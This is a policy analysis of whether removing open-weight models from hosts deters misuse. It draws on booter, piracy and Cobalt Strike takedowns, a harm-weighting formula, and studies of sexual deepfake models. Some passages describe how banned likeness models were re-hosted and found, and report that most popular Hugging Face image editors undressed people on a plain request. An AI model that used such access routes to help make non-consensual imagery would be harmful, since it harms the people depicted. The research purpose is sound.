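A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. The customer pays a few tens of dollars a month and enters a target website, which the booter floods with traffic until it stops working. The customer needs no technical skill, so booters are a good test of what happens when low-skill users lose a ready-made tool.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police action against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, with five years of attack records. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, but the effects of broader action lasted longer. In 2016 HackForums, a large online forum, shut the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter sites and prosecutors charged several people, after which attacks fell by about a third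 for at least 10 weeks.

A larger operation followed in December 2022, when the FBI seized 48 booter sites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized booters came back under new addresses, typically within a day. The new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, so many customers evidently did not follow them. But attacks worldwide fell by only 20–40%, and the effect lasted six weeks at most. Presumably many of the missing customers, who had very little skill, had found another booter, which is the kind of displacement that critics of takedowns predict.

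People who work on cybercrime often conclude that takedowns have to be repeated to have any effect. The short life of each effect supports this conclusion. If attacks recover within six weeks, police would need eight or nine operations a year to keep the numbers down. But repetition may not be enough. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more sites, most of them booters that had returned after the first round. Every one came back, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed. The stronger evidence for repeating takedowns comes from the booters' own chat channels, where Vu and colleagues saw that users felt less safe and some operators gave up the business.

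The campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike is the best example of continuous pressure. Companies use the program to test their own defences by imitating an intruder, but criminals use pirated copies to break into networks, including those of hospitals. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra (which sells the program) and Health-ISAC (through which health organisations share information about threats) to disrupt the servers and web addresses behind these copies. They continued to do so week after week. European and American police joined the effort in June 2024 with an operation that took 593 internet addresses offline.

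Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see in use had fallen by 80% in two years. That effect lasted much longer than any booter takedown's, but the evidence is the weakest in this group of studies, because Fortra did its own counting, has a commercial interest in the result and offered no comparison with similar tools that nobody was pursuing. Some attackers may have hidden their servers better or moved to Sliver, a similar free program. A count of copies in use also doesn't show whether the people who stopped were beginners or experts, or whether hospitals suffered fewer attacks.

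### Which comparison is closest?

Friction seems to have worked best on people who wanted the thing only a little or on impulse, and when the remaining substitutes were few or harmless. Closing many sources at once, and continuing to close them, also helped. A takedown can meet some of these conditions, but model weights, unlike most of the things in these studies, can be copied perfectly, and anyone who has a copy never needs the source again.

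| What the obstacle restricted | Can users copy it freely? | Do users need the source again? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked news and social media | Partly | Yes, for anything new |
| Pirated films | Yes | Yes, for each new film |
| Paracetamol | No | Yes, once the tablets run out |
| Booters | No | Yes, for each attack |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike | Yes | No, but it needs a server that others can find |
| Open-weight models | Yes | No, unless the user wants a newer model |

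Limits on paracetamol sales are the most distant comparison. Households use up their tablets, so limiting new sales gradually reduces the supply at home, but people don't use up the models they have downloaded. A takedown could still delay someone until an impulse passes, but only if they haven't already downloaded the model.

Booters are a good guide to services that run a model for customers, such as the Telegram bots that 10a Labs found, but a poor guide to models that people run at home. Such a service needs servers, a way to take payments and an address that customers can find. It can fail when a supplier drops it, as the sexual deepfake site MrDeepfakes did in 2025. The operator of a service that has shut down can also reopen it under a new name, and open-weight models make this easier because the operator can download the weights again or restore them from a backup.

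Cobalt Strike, like an open-weight model, is software that criminals copy and pass around. Fortra and its partners got their results by going after the servers through which attackers control the computers they have broken into, not by deleting copies. Those servers can be found because they have to be on the internet, but a model on a home computer gives off no such signal. The campaign therefore supports pursuing the infrastructure that criminals use alongside a model, but it is little evidence on whether to remove the model from a host.

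Piracy is the closest comparison for a model that people download. In both cases the files survive, ordinary users depend on a few convenient sites, and strangers' copies may contain malware. Removing one source of pirated files mostly sends people to the next one, while removing many together makes some of them give up, and the same is very probably true of models. The 7–12% figure measures extra visits to legal streaming services, not the share of people who stopped pirating, so it can't be used to estimate what share of users model takedowns would deter.

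A takedown may also achieve less than the British blocks did. The providers that carried out the blocks served 98% of the market. No authority has comparable reach over model hosts, though Hugging Face and the Ollama registry could achieve much of that reach by acting together. Someone who pirates films also faces the block each time they want a new film, while someone looking for a model has to obtain it only once.

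One difference that favours takedowns is that models go out of date, so people who want the newest one have to return to the hosts every few months. If the hosts keep removing uncensored versions as they appear, casual users may be stuck with old ones. This would take steady work, because converting or compressing a model changes the file, and an automatic check for identical re-uploads would miss it.

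Partial enforcement is also unusually effective against piracy because the harm is spread over millions of users, so discouraging a few per cent of them removes roughly a few per cent of the harm. Fake nudes and crude online attacks may be somewhat similar, since many different people commit them. Biological attacks are different because a single person who gets through could do most of the damage, and none of these studies followed people as determined as such an attacker would be.

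## How can the value of partial friction be calculated?

A useful calculation treats each kind of misuser separately and weights each by the harm they would do, because a few people could do most of the harm. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses.

### Adding up the harm

Start by sorting the people who might misuse a model into groups. For each group, let *N* be the number of people in it, *p* the chance that any one of them causes the harm within a stated period, such as a year, and *h* the size of the harm if they do. Multiplying the three gives the group's expected harm. The total for all the groups is *R*, the expected harm without a takedown:

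*R* = the sum over all groups of *N* × *p* × *h*

Models of hacking risk use much the same formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks of each kind by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also splits the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. In the formula above, *p* covers both a person's attempts and their chance of success.

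The value of *p* should include only what the model adds. If someone has a 3% chance of breaking into a company without the model and a 5% chance with it, their *p* is 2%, because a takedown can't prevent the break-ins they would have managed anyway.

Now let *d* be a group's deterred share. The harm that the takedown prevents is:

*r* = the sum over all groups of *d* × *N* × *p* × *h*

Dividing *r* by *R* gives the proportional fall in risk. This equals the average deterred share, with each group weighted by its share of the total harm:

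*r* / *R* = the sum over all groups of *d* × (the group's share of *R*)

The value of partial friction depends on how much harm the people it stops would have done. A takedown could stop 99% of the people who would misuse a model and still hardly reduce the risk if the remaining 1% would do nearly all the damage.

The formula works best when the members of each group are alike. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and patience. For a takedown, computing skill probably has the most effect on *d*, knowledge of the field has the most effect on *p*, and patience affects both. Treating "low-skill users" as a single group could therefore be misleading. The group might include a biologist who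 can't use a command line and a teenager who can but knows little biology. A takedown is more likely to stop the biologist, who is far more dangerous.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the formula behaves. Suppose 10,000 casual abusers might use a model, each with a one-in-ten chance of doing one unit of harm. There are also 20 capable actors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe of 1,000,000 units. A takedown deters 60% of the casual abusers and 2% of the capable actors.

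| Group | People | Chance each causes the harm | Size of the harm | Expected harm | Deterred share | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Capable actors | 20 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Total | 10,020 | | | 21,000 | | 1,000 |

The takedown stops about 60% of the people but prevents only 1,000 of the 21,000 units of harm, or about 5%. Critics could fairly say that the risk has barely changed, and such a takedown would rarely be enough. It may still be worth doing, depending on whether preventing those 1,000 units outweighs the takedown's drawbacks. The 1,000 units equal the harm that all the casual abusers together would have done.

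The capable actors account for 400 of the units saved, even though the takedown stops, on average, less than one of them. Each extra percentage point of deterrence saves 200 units among capable actors and only 10 among casual abusers. If the takedown deterred 0% of capable actors instead of 2%, the total saving would be 600 units, and at 5% it would be 1,600. An error of 20 percentage points about the casual abusers would change the total by only 200 units. Defenders of takedowns tend to concede that capable actors will get through, but the saving is 1,000 units larger if 95% of them do than if all of them do.

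The calculation changes if 5,000 novices could also cause the same catastrophe with the model's help, though researchers disagree about whether such people exist. If each has a four-in-a-million chance of causing one, together they have a 2% chance, the same as the capable actors. Their expected harm is therefore also 20,000 units, which brings the total to 41,000. If the takedown deters 60% of these novices too, it prevents another 12,000 units, and the saving rises to 13,000 of 41,000, or 32%.

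The result also depends on the choice of units. Counting a catastrophe as a million times as harmful as one casual abuse is a moral judgment, and anyone who would rather not make it can calculate the value of friction separately for each kind of harm.

### The same formula with published estimates

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much extra damage hackers would do if the public had API access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Their total is $67.9 billion a year, which they divide among five tiers of attacker. The two lowest tiers, which rely on large numbers of attacks, account for $49.65 billion of that, and the two highest for about $0.25 billion.

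If a takedown deterred 60% of the two lowest tiers and 2% of everyone else, it would prevent 44% of this damage. If it deterred 60% of the lowest tier alone and 2% of the rest, it would prevent 25%. Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights would double the damage from every tier, so these percentages don't change. The deterred shares are nearly the same as in the invented example, but a takedown looks five to nine times as effective because low-skill attackers do most of the harm.

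But Anterola and colleagues chose figures for each tier that would add up to an outside estimate of global cybercrime losses, and they describe assigning most of the harm to the lower tiers as a modelling choice. Their division of the harm is therefore not evidence that low-skill attackers cause most of it.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a similar formula for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI systems coach people through the technical and practical work, and the number of people who could carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than the biology PhDs who were capable already. A takedown that reversed the whole increase in headcount would therefore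 reduce the risk by a smaller factor than the headcount.

### Do the dangerous people give up?

The saving of 32% depends on the assumption that the novices who give up would have been as likely to succeed as those who carry on, but many of them might have given up later anyway.

Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 novices still give up, but these 3,000 had only a tenth of the group's total chance of success. The takedown then prevents 2,000 units of the novices' harm instead of 12,000, and the total harm prevented falls to 3,000 units, or 7%. This requires the novices who carry on to be, on average, about 13 times as likely to succeed as those who give up.

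A ratio of 13 is plausible. Righetti used case studies of terrorism and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters to estimate how long would-be attackers persist. Of those who put in at least a month, about 16% would carry on for six months. But the median survey answers imply that, among people with a science or engineering degree, those prepared to spend at least six months account for 85% of successes, and those prepared to spend a year account for 63%. By a rough calculation, someone who would keep going for six months is about 30 times as likely to succeed as someone who would stop sooner.

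For this reason, *d* must be the share of would-be *successes* that the takedown prevents. Among casual abusers, who face few further steps, this share is nearly the same as the share who give up.

Two things could bring the figure back up towards 60%. First, patience in a laboratory doesn't guarantee patience with software, so a takedown might stop some people who would have persevered with the biology. Second, a good enough model would make patience less important. Righetti points out that few novices last longer than three to six months, so AI would have to help people who stop by then to add much to the number who succeed. A model that did this would make impatient people dangerous, so a takedown that discouraged them would prevent more harm.

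### How quickly people find a substitute

So far, the deterred share has been a fixed number, but it shrinks as people find mirrors or other models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate how fast the share shrinks. The paper is about whether a developer should publish a model's weights or withhold them, a decision that comes before any takedown.

In Commey's model, everyone who can't get the withheld model looks for an adequate substitute, by theft, by building one or by waiting for a competitor's release. Each group finds substitutes at its own constant average rate. The chance that someone still lacks one at time *t* is:

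e^(−rate × *t*)

Here e is about 2.718, and the mean search time is 1 divided by the rate. The table shows results for a fast group with a mean search time of one month and a slow group with a mean of two years.

| Time since the search began | Still without a copy, mean search of one month | Still without a copy, mean search of two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 37% | 96% |
| 3 months | 5% | 88% |
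| 6 months | Less than 1% | 78% |
| 1 year | Almost nobody | 61% |

Commey multiplies this chance by the model's usefulness to calculate how much each group has gained from its publication by a given date. Sophisticated attackers who would soon have had a substitute anyway gain little. Opportunistic attackers, whose rate Commey takes to be near zero, gain almost the full benefit of the release. This makes the argument for friction precise, but Commey assumes the near-zero rate rather than measuring it.

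The cost of a takedown, *c*, can include harm to defenders of computer networks. If defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated attackers do, withholding a model holds them back for longer than it does the attackers, and a takedown can have the same effect.

### From withholding to takedowns

Commey's formula needs several changes before it can describe a takedown. Some people will have downloaded the model already, and for them there is nothing to search for. If 30% of a group saved the files in time, the deterred share can't exceed 70%, however rare mirrors are:

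*d* = (1 − the share who already have a copy) × e^(−rate × *t*)

The rate is also higher than for a model that nobody has published, because people can look for mirrors as well as substitutes. In Commey's model, the rates for independent ways of getting a model add up. Suppose someone would need two years on average to find a substitute by other means, but only four months to find a mirror. With both options, they would need about three and a half months on average, and the chance that they still have no model after three months would be 42%, compared with 88% if they could only look for a substitute. If hosts removed enough mirrors that finding one took a year on average, the chance would rise to 69%. Opportunistic attackers are unlikely to have a rate near zero after a takedown unless hosts also deal with the mirrors.

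In the basic version, Commey assumes that everyone can use an open model as soon as it comes out, although an extension allows for delays. A takedown calculation should count only the people who could run the model. The developer permanently lost control of the weights before the takedown, so the calculation should leave out that loss, which Commey counts among the main drawbacks of publication.

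Commey's paper also makes a comparison that is closer to a takedown, between an open model with removable safeguards and one with almost none. Sophisticated attackers strip the safeguards, so they do equally well with either version. The safeguards can still be worth having if they deter enough opportunistic misuse to outweigh the legitimate work they obstruct. By the same reasoning, a takedown can be worth doing even if it has no effect on capable actors.

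A constant rate also implies that everyone eventually finds a copy, whereas the case for friction depends largely on people who give up. Imagine a group in which half the members find a mirror within a few days and the other half never look. After three months 50% are without a copy, and the same is true after a year. Fitting a constant rate to the three-month figure would give 6% after a year. It is better to treat people who give up as a separate group with a rate of zero, but the answer then depends on the size of that group, which nobody has counted.

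### What does a delay prevent?

Some harms, such as fake nudes, build up steadily for as long as people have the model. A takedown prevents these harms only while people are without a copy, so its effect depends on the mean time they take to find another. If casual abusers need a month on average, the takedown prevents one month's worth of their abuse in total, no matter how long it stays in force.

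A delay of a few weeks may not prevent a project that takes many months, such as a biological attack. The calculation should therefore use the share of people who still lack a model when they need it. The invented example gave no date for its 60%. If 60% of casual abusers and novices still lack a copy after three months, and the same proportion of those remaining get one every three months, only 13% lack one after a year, and almost none of the capable actors do. For harm that depends on who has the model at that point, the saving falls from 32% to less than 7%, even on the generous assumption that the novices who give up are as dangerous as the rest.

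### When a comparable model arrives

These calculations assume that people find substitutes one by one, but a new open-weight model reaches everybody on the same day. Once someone publishes a comparable model that will carry out the same harmful requests, the deterred share drops to roughly zero among users who can run it. Commey acknowledges that the formula assumes there are no such common shocks.

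The shock most shortens the delay for the slowest searchers, who were the best reason for the takedown. Suppose a comparable model comes out six months after the takedown. The delay barely changes for people with a mean search of one month, because nearly all of them have already found a copy. People with a mean search of two years would have spent an average of 24 months without a model, but now spend only 5.3, so they lose more than three quarters of their delay.

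The wait may be much shorter than six months. Commey cites an estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. That lag matters more when a developer withholds a model than when a host removes an open one, because a rival model may already be on the same site. Tse and colleagues say a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also find that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was available before.

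One developer did make such a comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices tried to plan a biological attack using either Beam, then unreleased, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing Beam with a model that people could already get was the right design, but ten people per group are far too few to support that conclusion. If each novice had the four-in-a-million chance from the invented example, even a trial with thousands of participants would almost certainly fail to detect it.

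The benefit of takedowns has to be calculated for a whole policy as well as for each model, because the availability of substitutes can make the benefit look too small when each model is judged separately. Suppose a host has ten uncensored models that are equally useful for some crime. Removing any one of them prevents nothing, because nine are left, so a host that judged each case separately would keep all ten. But removing all ten might deter a good many people. A policy of removing the uncensored versions of each new model as they appear could also preserve some of this benefit after the new model arrives.

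### Which guesses matter most?

Some mistakes in the inputs barely change the proportional saving. In the example with novices, halving the size of a catastrophe leaves the saving at about 32%, because harm from novices and capable actors falls equally. But it almost halves the number of units saved, which matters when weighing a takedown's benefits against its drawbacks.

The novices' chance of success matters much more. The takedown would prevent about 10% of the total harm if that chance were ten times lower than assumed, at four in ten million, and 55% if it were ten times higher. Nobody can tell these chances apart by experiment, so people who agree on everything else could reasonably disagree about whether the takedown does much good.

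Published models have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues used two methods to estimate the chance that one type of corporate break-in would succeed, and got 60% and 8.4%. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for estimates, then asked again after the experts had discussed their disagreements. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their study's exact numbers for decisions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs within each of three sets of ranges. Keeping a model under the developer's control was the best policy in 8% of cases with the narrowest ranges and 32% with the widest, so the result depended heavily on which input values the analyst considered possible.

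A single percentage for the value of a takedown therefore deserves little trust. The calculation is more useful for finding which number a disagreement depends on. Search time should be one of the easier numbers to measure. Researchers could ask people with different levels of computing skill to find and run a copy of a harmless model that its host has removed, then record how long each person takes and how many give up. Volunteers may be more or less persistent than people who want to do harm, but even a rough result would be better than assuming that almost nobody gives up.

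## Do takedowns reduce sexual deepfakes?

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene without their consent. Friction ought to work better against this harm than against almost any other because, as with piracy, the harm is spread over many people. Most offenders have little skill, and each new victim requires a separate act, so a takedown that stops a fifth of offenders should prevent roughly a fifth of the harm.

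Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. They point out that many perpetrators are teenagers, and they reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that restricting one model is pointless once others are in circulation. But their evidence that friction works comes mainly from online piracy. Casper also worked on both documents that make the general claim about takedowns, so this paper is not independent support for it.

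Some evidence now exists about deepfakes themselves, mostly from the spring of 2025, when Civitai restricted and then banned models of real people, the US Congress passed a law against deepfakes, and the best-known deepfake site closed.

### What Civitai deleted and what came back

Most of the models that Civitai banned were add-ons. Someone who wants pictures of a particular actress starts with a general image generator and adds a small file, called a LoRA, trained on her face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models on Hugging Face and Civitai before the ban, reports that training such a LoRA takes as few as 20 photographs. Someone who downloads a finished one doesn't need any photographs.

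Civitai restricted content showing real people in stages, under pressure from card payment processors. In April 2025 it stopped people from making money from this content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy its processor, and Civitai lost card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month it banned likeness models of real people, citing new laws as well as the processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for people making such material.

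The April rules prompted a wave of copying. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of harmful image models on eight hosts, found that 62% of the listings created that month were on a single archive site. The archive added 79% of its April listings on the 24th, the day after Civitai's announcement. This looks more like a bulk backup than the mass migration Wang and colleagues describe. Everything they found on the archive is a copy of something published elsewhere, and the people who make the models kept using Civitai, where the number of new harmful models barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

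After the May ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to University of Zurich researchers who had been tracking the site. In July, 404 Media used the researchers' list to look for the models elsewhere and found over 5,000 on Hugging Face. Hundreds of people had joined a Discord channel to preserve the models, and some shared a program that uploaded them in batches.

That is roughly one model in ten. The true share is probably higher, since the volunteers were still uploading and 404 Media could find only the copies listed on their lookup site. The rescued models may also have been the popular ones, so they could account for much more than a tenth of the use. Even so, the ban seems to have made many likeness models harder to get, at least for a while.

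The surviving copies were also harder to find. The volunteers gave them generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity returned nothing. Users had to know about the lookup site, which showed sample pictures and linked to the copies. The ban added one more search for people who knew the site's address, while others might well have concluded that the model was gone. Nobody has counted how many people knew about the site.

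More hosts, though not all, then tightened their rules. In July 2025 a second site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that makers were running out of easy places to host their work. Hugging Face was slower. When Transformer asked about the re-uploads for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a spokesperson invited people to report any that broke the rules. Some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These restrictions therefore left the biggest host open, unlike the later rounds of piracy blocking.

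### Shares of what?

Critics of takedowns can cite some striking survival rates for models, but the meaning of each rate depends on what it is a percentage of.

Wang and colleagues collected 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertise a use that at least one large host bans or restricts. About three quarters of the models involve sexual content and more than a third copy characters that somebody owns, but only 935, or 4%, are likenesses of real people, so the study is mostly not about deepfakes. One reason there are so few may be that the collection runs to May 2026, a year after Civitai's ban. The search also relied on keywords, so it missed models with innocent descriptions, such as the rescued ones with dull names.

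Wang and colleagues report that 40.76% of the models are mirrored across hosts. They count each copy as a separate model, so this is the share of listings labelled as copies (9,760 of 23,947). The archive, which lists only copies, accounts for 8,318 of these. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many originals have a backup. If there were ten originals and seven copies, 41% of the 17 listings would be copies, whether seven originals had one copy each or one original had all seven.

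The paper's abstract also states that 11.99% of the models remain accessible after a ban. According to the body of the paper, this is 997 of the 8,318 listings on the archive, all of them originally from Civitai. Those 997 are about 4% of all the models in the study. The percentage that matters for takedowns is the share of *banned* models that survive, which neither figure measures. Calculating it would require knowing how many banned models left no copy.

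The highest figure comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of a 4chan board where people ask strangers for sexual deepfakes. The board's users posted links to 1,451 sexual models, and 98.7% of the links led to one archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63.0% had been deleted at least once from the site that first published them. Cui and colleagues conclude that harmful models are hard to remove once published, and that hosts should focus on preventing their publication.

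They may be right, but the 63% is weak evidence because of how the models were sampled. The study counted only links that still worked, and the archive exists to preserve deleted models, so a high percentage was almost guaranteed. If hosts deleted 1,000 models and only 100 survived, on an archive that also listed 59 models nobody had deleted, then 63% of the archive's models would have been deleted at source, even though takedowns had eliminated 90% of their targets.

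The same problem affects the data on people. Someone who looks for a deleted model, fails and gives up doesn't post a link or upload a picture, so studies of links and pictures include only people who succeeded. The research on booters avoided this by comparing visits to the seized sites with visits to their replacements. The equivalent here would be comparing a model's weekly downloads before its deletion with the downloads of all its copies afterwards, which none of these studies does.

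Wang and colleagues found a weakness in the archive that hosts could use. About a quarter of its harmful listings link to files on Hugging Face, which were uploaded by just 424 accounts. A third of the repositories involved hold more than 100 model files each. Most have no description, which makes them hard for moderators to notice but easy to find through the archive's links. Hugging Face could quickly break many of those links. Some of the listings have other download links, and the volunteers would presumably start again, but they would have to repeat the work after each takedown.

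### People who ask and people who supply

Many unskilled offenders on 4chan ask other users to make the images, whereas the threat model at the start of this section assumes they make the images themselves. Over 41 days in early 2026, Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the board and 16,876 requests for them. Typically someone posts an ordinary photograph of a woman, says what they want done to it, and waits for a "provider", a user with the models, hardware and know-how.

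Just 61 named accounts, each of which posted at least five deepfakes, made 21% of the total, and the busiest made 780. About 90% of all posts on the board are anonymous, so no one knows how concentrated the rest of the production is. Requests peaked when the busiest provider opened a new thread, which suggests that supply creates some of the demand.

Like users of Telegram bots, the requesters never look for a model themselves, so a takedown would have to stop the provider, who is more likely to have kept a copy. But stopping one provider might leave dozens or hundreds of requests unanswered.

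The requests may also be the best evidence in this field for the friction view. Only 22.6% received a matching reply. The true rate is higher, because Cui and colleagues matched requests to replies using face-comparison software, which misses unclear faces. Some disappointed requesters will have gone elsewhere. Still, they all wanted a deepfake enough to ask a stranger for it, and most apparently did not get one in that thread. So it seems to matter a good deal whether unskilled people have a tool they can use on their own.

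Making a sexual deepfake often doesn't require a likeness model. An automated classifier, which was about 88% accurate in a small check, found that three quarters of the requests and 56% of the finished deepfakes were of people who are not celebrities. But 98.6% of the sexual likeness models that users linked to were of famous women. Nobody has published a likeness model of a requester's colleague, but the requester doesn't need one, because current software can undress or animate a person from a single photograph.

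Civitai's ban therefore mostly protects celebrities. Cui and colleagues found that SDXL, an image generator with many shared likeness models, was used to make 36% of the celebrity images and 18% of the others. Sparing some celebrities is a real benefit, but the ban does little for a schoolgirl whose classmate has her Instagram photos.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

The closest thing to a before-and-after test is *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a company it depended on stopped serving it. Cuevas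 and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one and asked whether deepfake activity then fell on 4chan and two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

Simply comparing activity before and after would not work, because a whole site may be growing or shrinking for other reasons. So they used a method called synthetic control. Each site has a section for deepfakes and many sections for other pornography. From the weeks before the vote, the method finds the weighted average of the other sections that most closely tracks the deepfake section. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The same weighted average in the weeks after the vote serves as an estimate of what would have happened in the deepfake section without the two events. For each week:

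gap = posts in the deepfake section − the sum over the other sections of (weight × posts)

The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, with 23 of them after the vote.

To see whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the analysis for each of the other sections, as if the events had affected that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the fit became after the vote. The deepfake section would have about a 1 in 27 chance of ranking first out of 27 by luck.

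| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
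| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Five of the seven measures rose well above the expected level and stayed there. Any change in the other two could be due to chance. None of these results suggests that the law and the closure deterred people from using these sites.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also say that activity moved from one place to another, which is harder to establish. On Website A, the gap for the deepfake section began to open in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to a British online-safety deadline on 16 March. The gap is about the same size if the start date is moved back to that deadline, but this doesn't show what caused it. On 4chan, a rank of first out of ten could occur by chance one time in ten, and an outage had taken the site down for 11 days shortly before the vote. Website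 B had only recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, so some of the rise there may come from people starting to use it.

A bigger problem is that deepfake tools were improving throughout. Better tools would increase deepfake posts without affecting most other pornography, so the synthetic control estimate would include that increase in the effect of the two events.

The size of the rise is also evidence against simple displacement. An earlier study, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro use for comparison, counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 a week over the site's seven years. The gap on Website A alone is more than five times as large. Users who moved from MrDeepfakes can't account for it unless they posted far more after moving, or unless many people who had only watched began to post. Total posting across the four sites almost certainly rose after the closure, but it might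 have risen anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also did not measure how many people viewed deepfakes, which losing a famous site could have affected most.

The closure of MrDeepfakes is only indirect evidence about model takedowns, because the site was a community rather than a model host. People went there to share finished videos, commission new ones and swap advice, and closing it did not remove any models from download sites or anybody's computer.

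The same data can be used to test the effect of Civitai's ban more directly. During those 23 weeks, Civitai lost card payments, banned real people and deleted its 50,000 likeness models. If this had cut production sharply, the deepfake sections should have dipped below their expected levels, and none clearly did. The only one to fall was the "Celebrities" section of Website B, where a shortage of likeness models ought to show up first. But seven of the other sections in that comparison deviated more from their expected levels, and the "Celebrities" label isn't limited to fakes. The results count against a large effect from the ban, but they are compatible with a modest one hidden by the general growth in deepfakes.

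### Ordinary image editors

People who want to undress someone in a photograph don't need a model designed for it. Hugging Face's Spaces are free demonstrations that run a model in the browser. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine models behind the top-ranked Spaces in the "Image Editing" category. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in one plain sentence for the same picture without the clothes. Seven of the nine models produced the requested image (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026).

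The test was small, with one picture and one request per model, but it probably understates what the models can do because it didn't use any tricks to get round safeguards. Its results mean that deleting only specialised models leaves a good substitute on the same host, and one that is easier to use because it needs no download, add-on or graphics card. Such a takedown would likely deter almost no one who wants to make a sexual deepfake from a photograph of a neighbour.

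Deleting the general editors as well would affect ordinary users much more. Bouchaud and Semenzin got a rough measure of this by setting up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. About a quarter were for everyday jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. The other 73% were sexual, and most of those asked to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a child. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, although nobody could tell how many of the rest showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

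This experiment is unusual because it observed people whose attempt had failed. It did not record who they were, to protect their privacy, so it can't show whether they gave up or tried another Space.

An older case suggests that they would have tried the next one. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, after filtering adult pictures out of its training data. Users could have retrained it on pornography, but hardly any did. Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 models on Civitai based on version 2 and tagged as sexual, against 37,075 based on version 1, whose training data had not been filtered this way. Other differences between the versions may have contributed. Still, a modest obstacle seems to have put off nearly everyone, as defenders of friction would predict. But it did not reduce the amount of AI pornography, because version 1 was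 still available and people kept using it.

Closed services can be substitutes too, because someone who can make a sexual deepfake with an app has no reason to look for model weights. *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), a summary in the OECD's incident database, reports that the two platforms sent over 5.7 million users to "nudify" apps in the four months to March 2026. The figure comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the closed model built into X, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

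Somebody runs these services and can change how they work, which helps anyone trying to stop them. Only 3% of the popular Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited checked their output for explicit images, and none checked users' requests. Hugging Face could require such checks on every Space, and users could not switch them off. In August 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* announced a prototype that automatically detects Spaces capable of undressing people, so finding them need not depend on complaints. A filter would also leave background removal and picture restoration available, while deleting the models would not.

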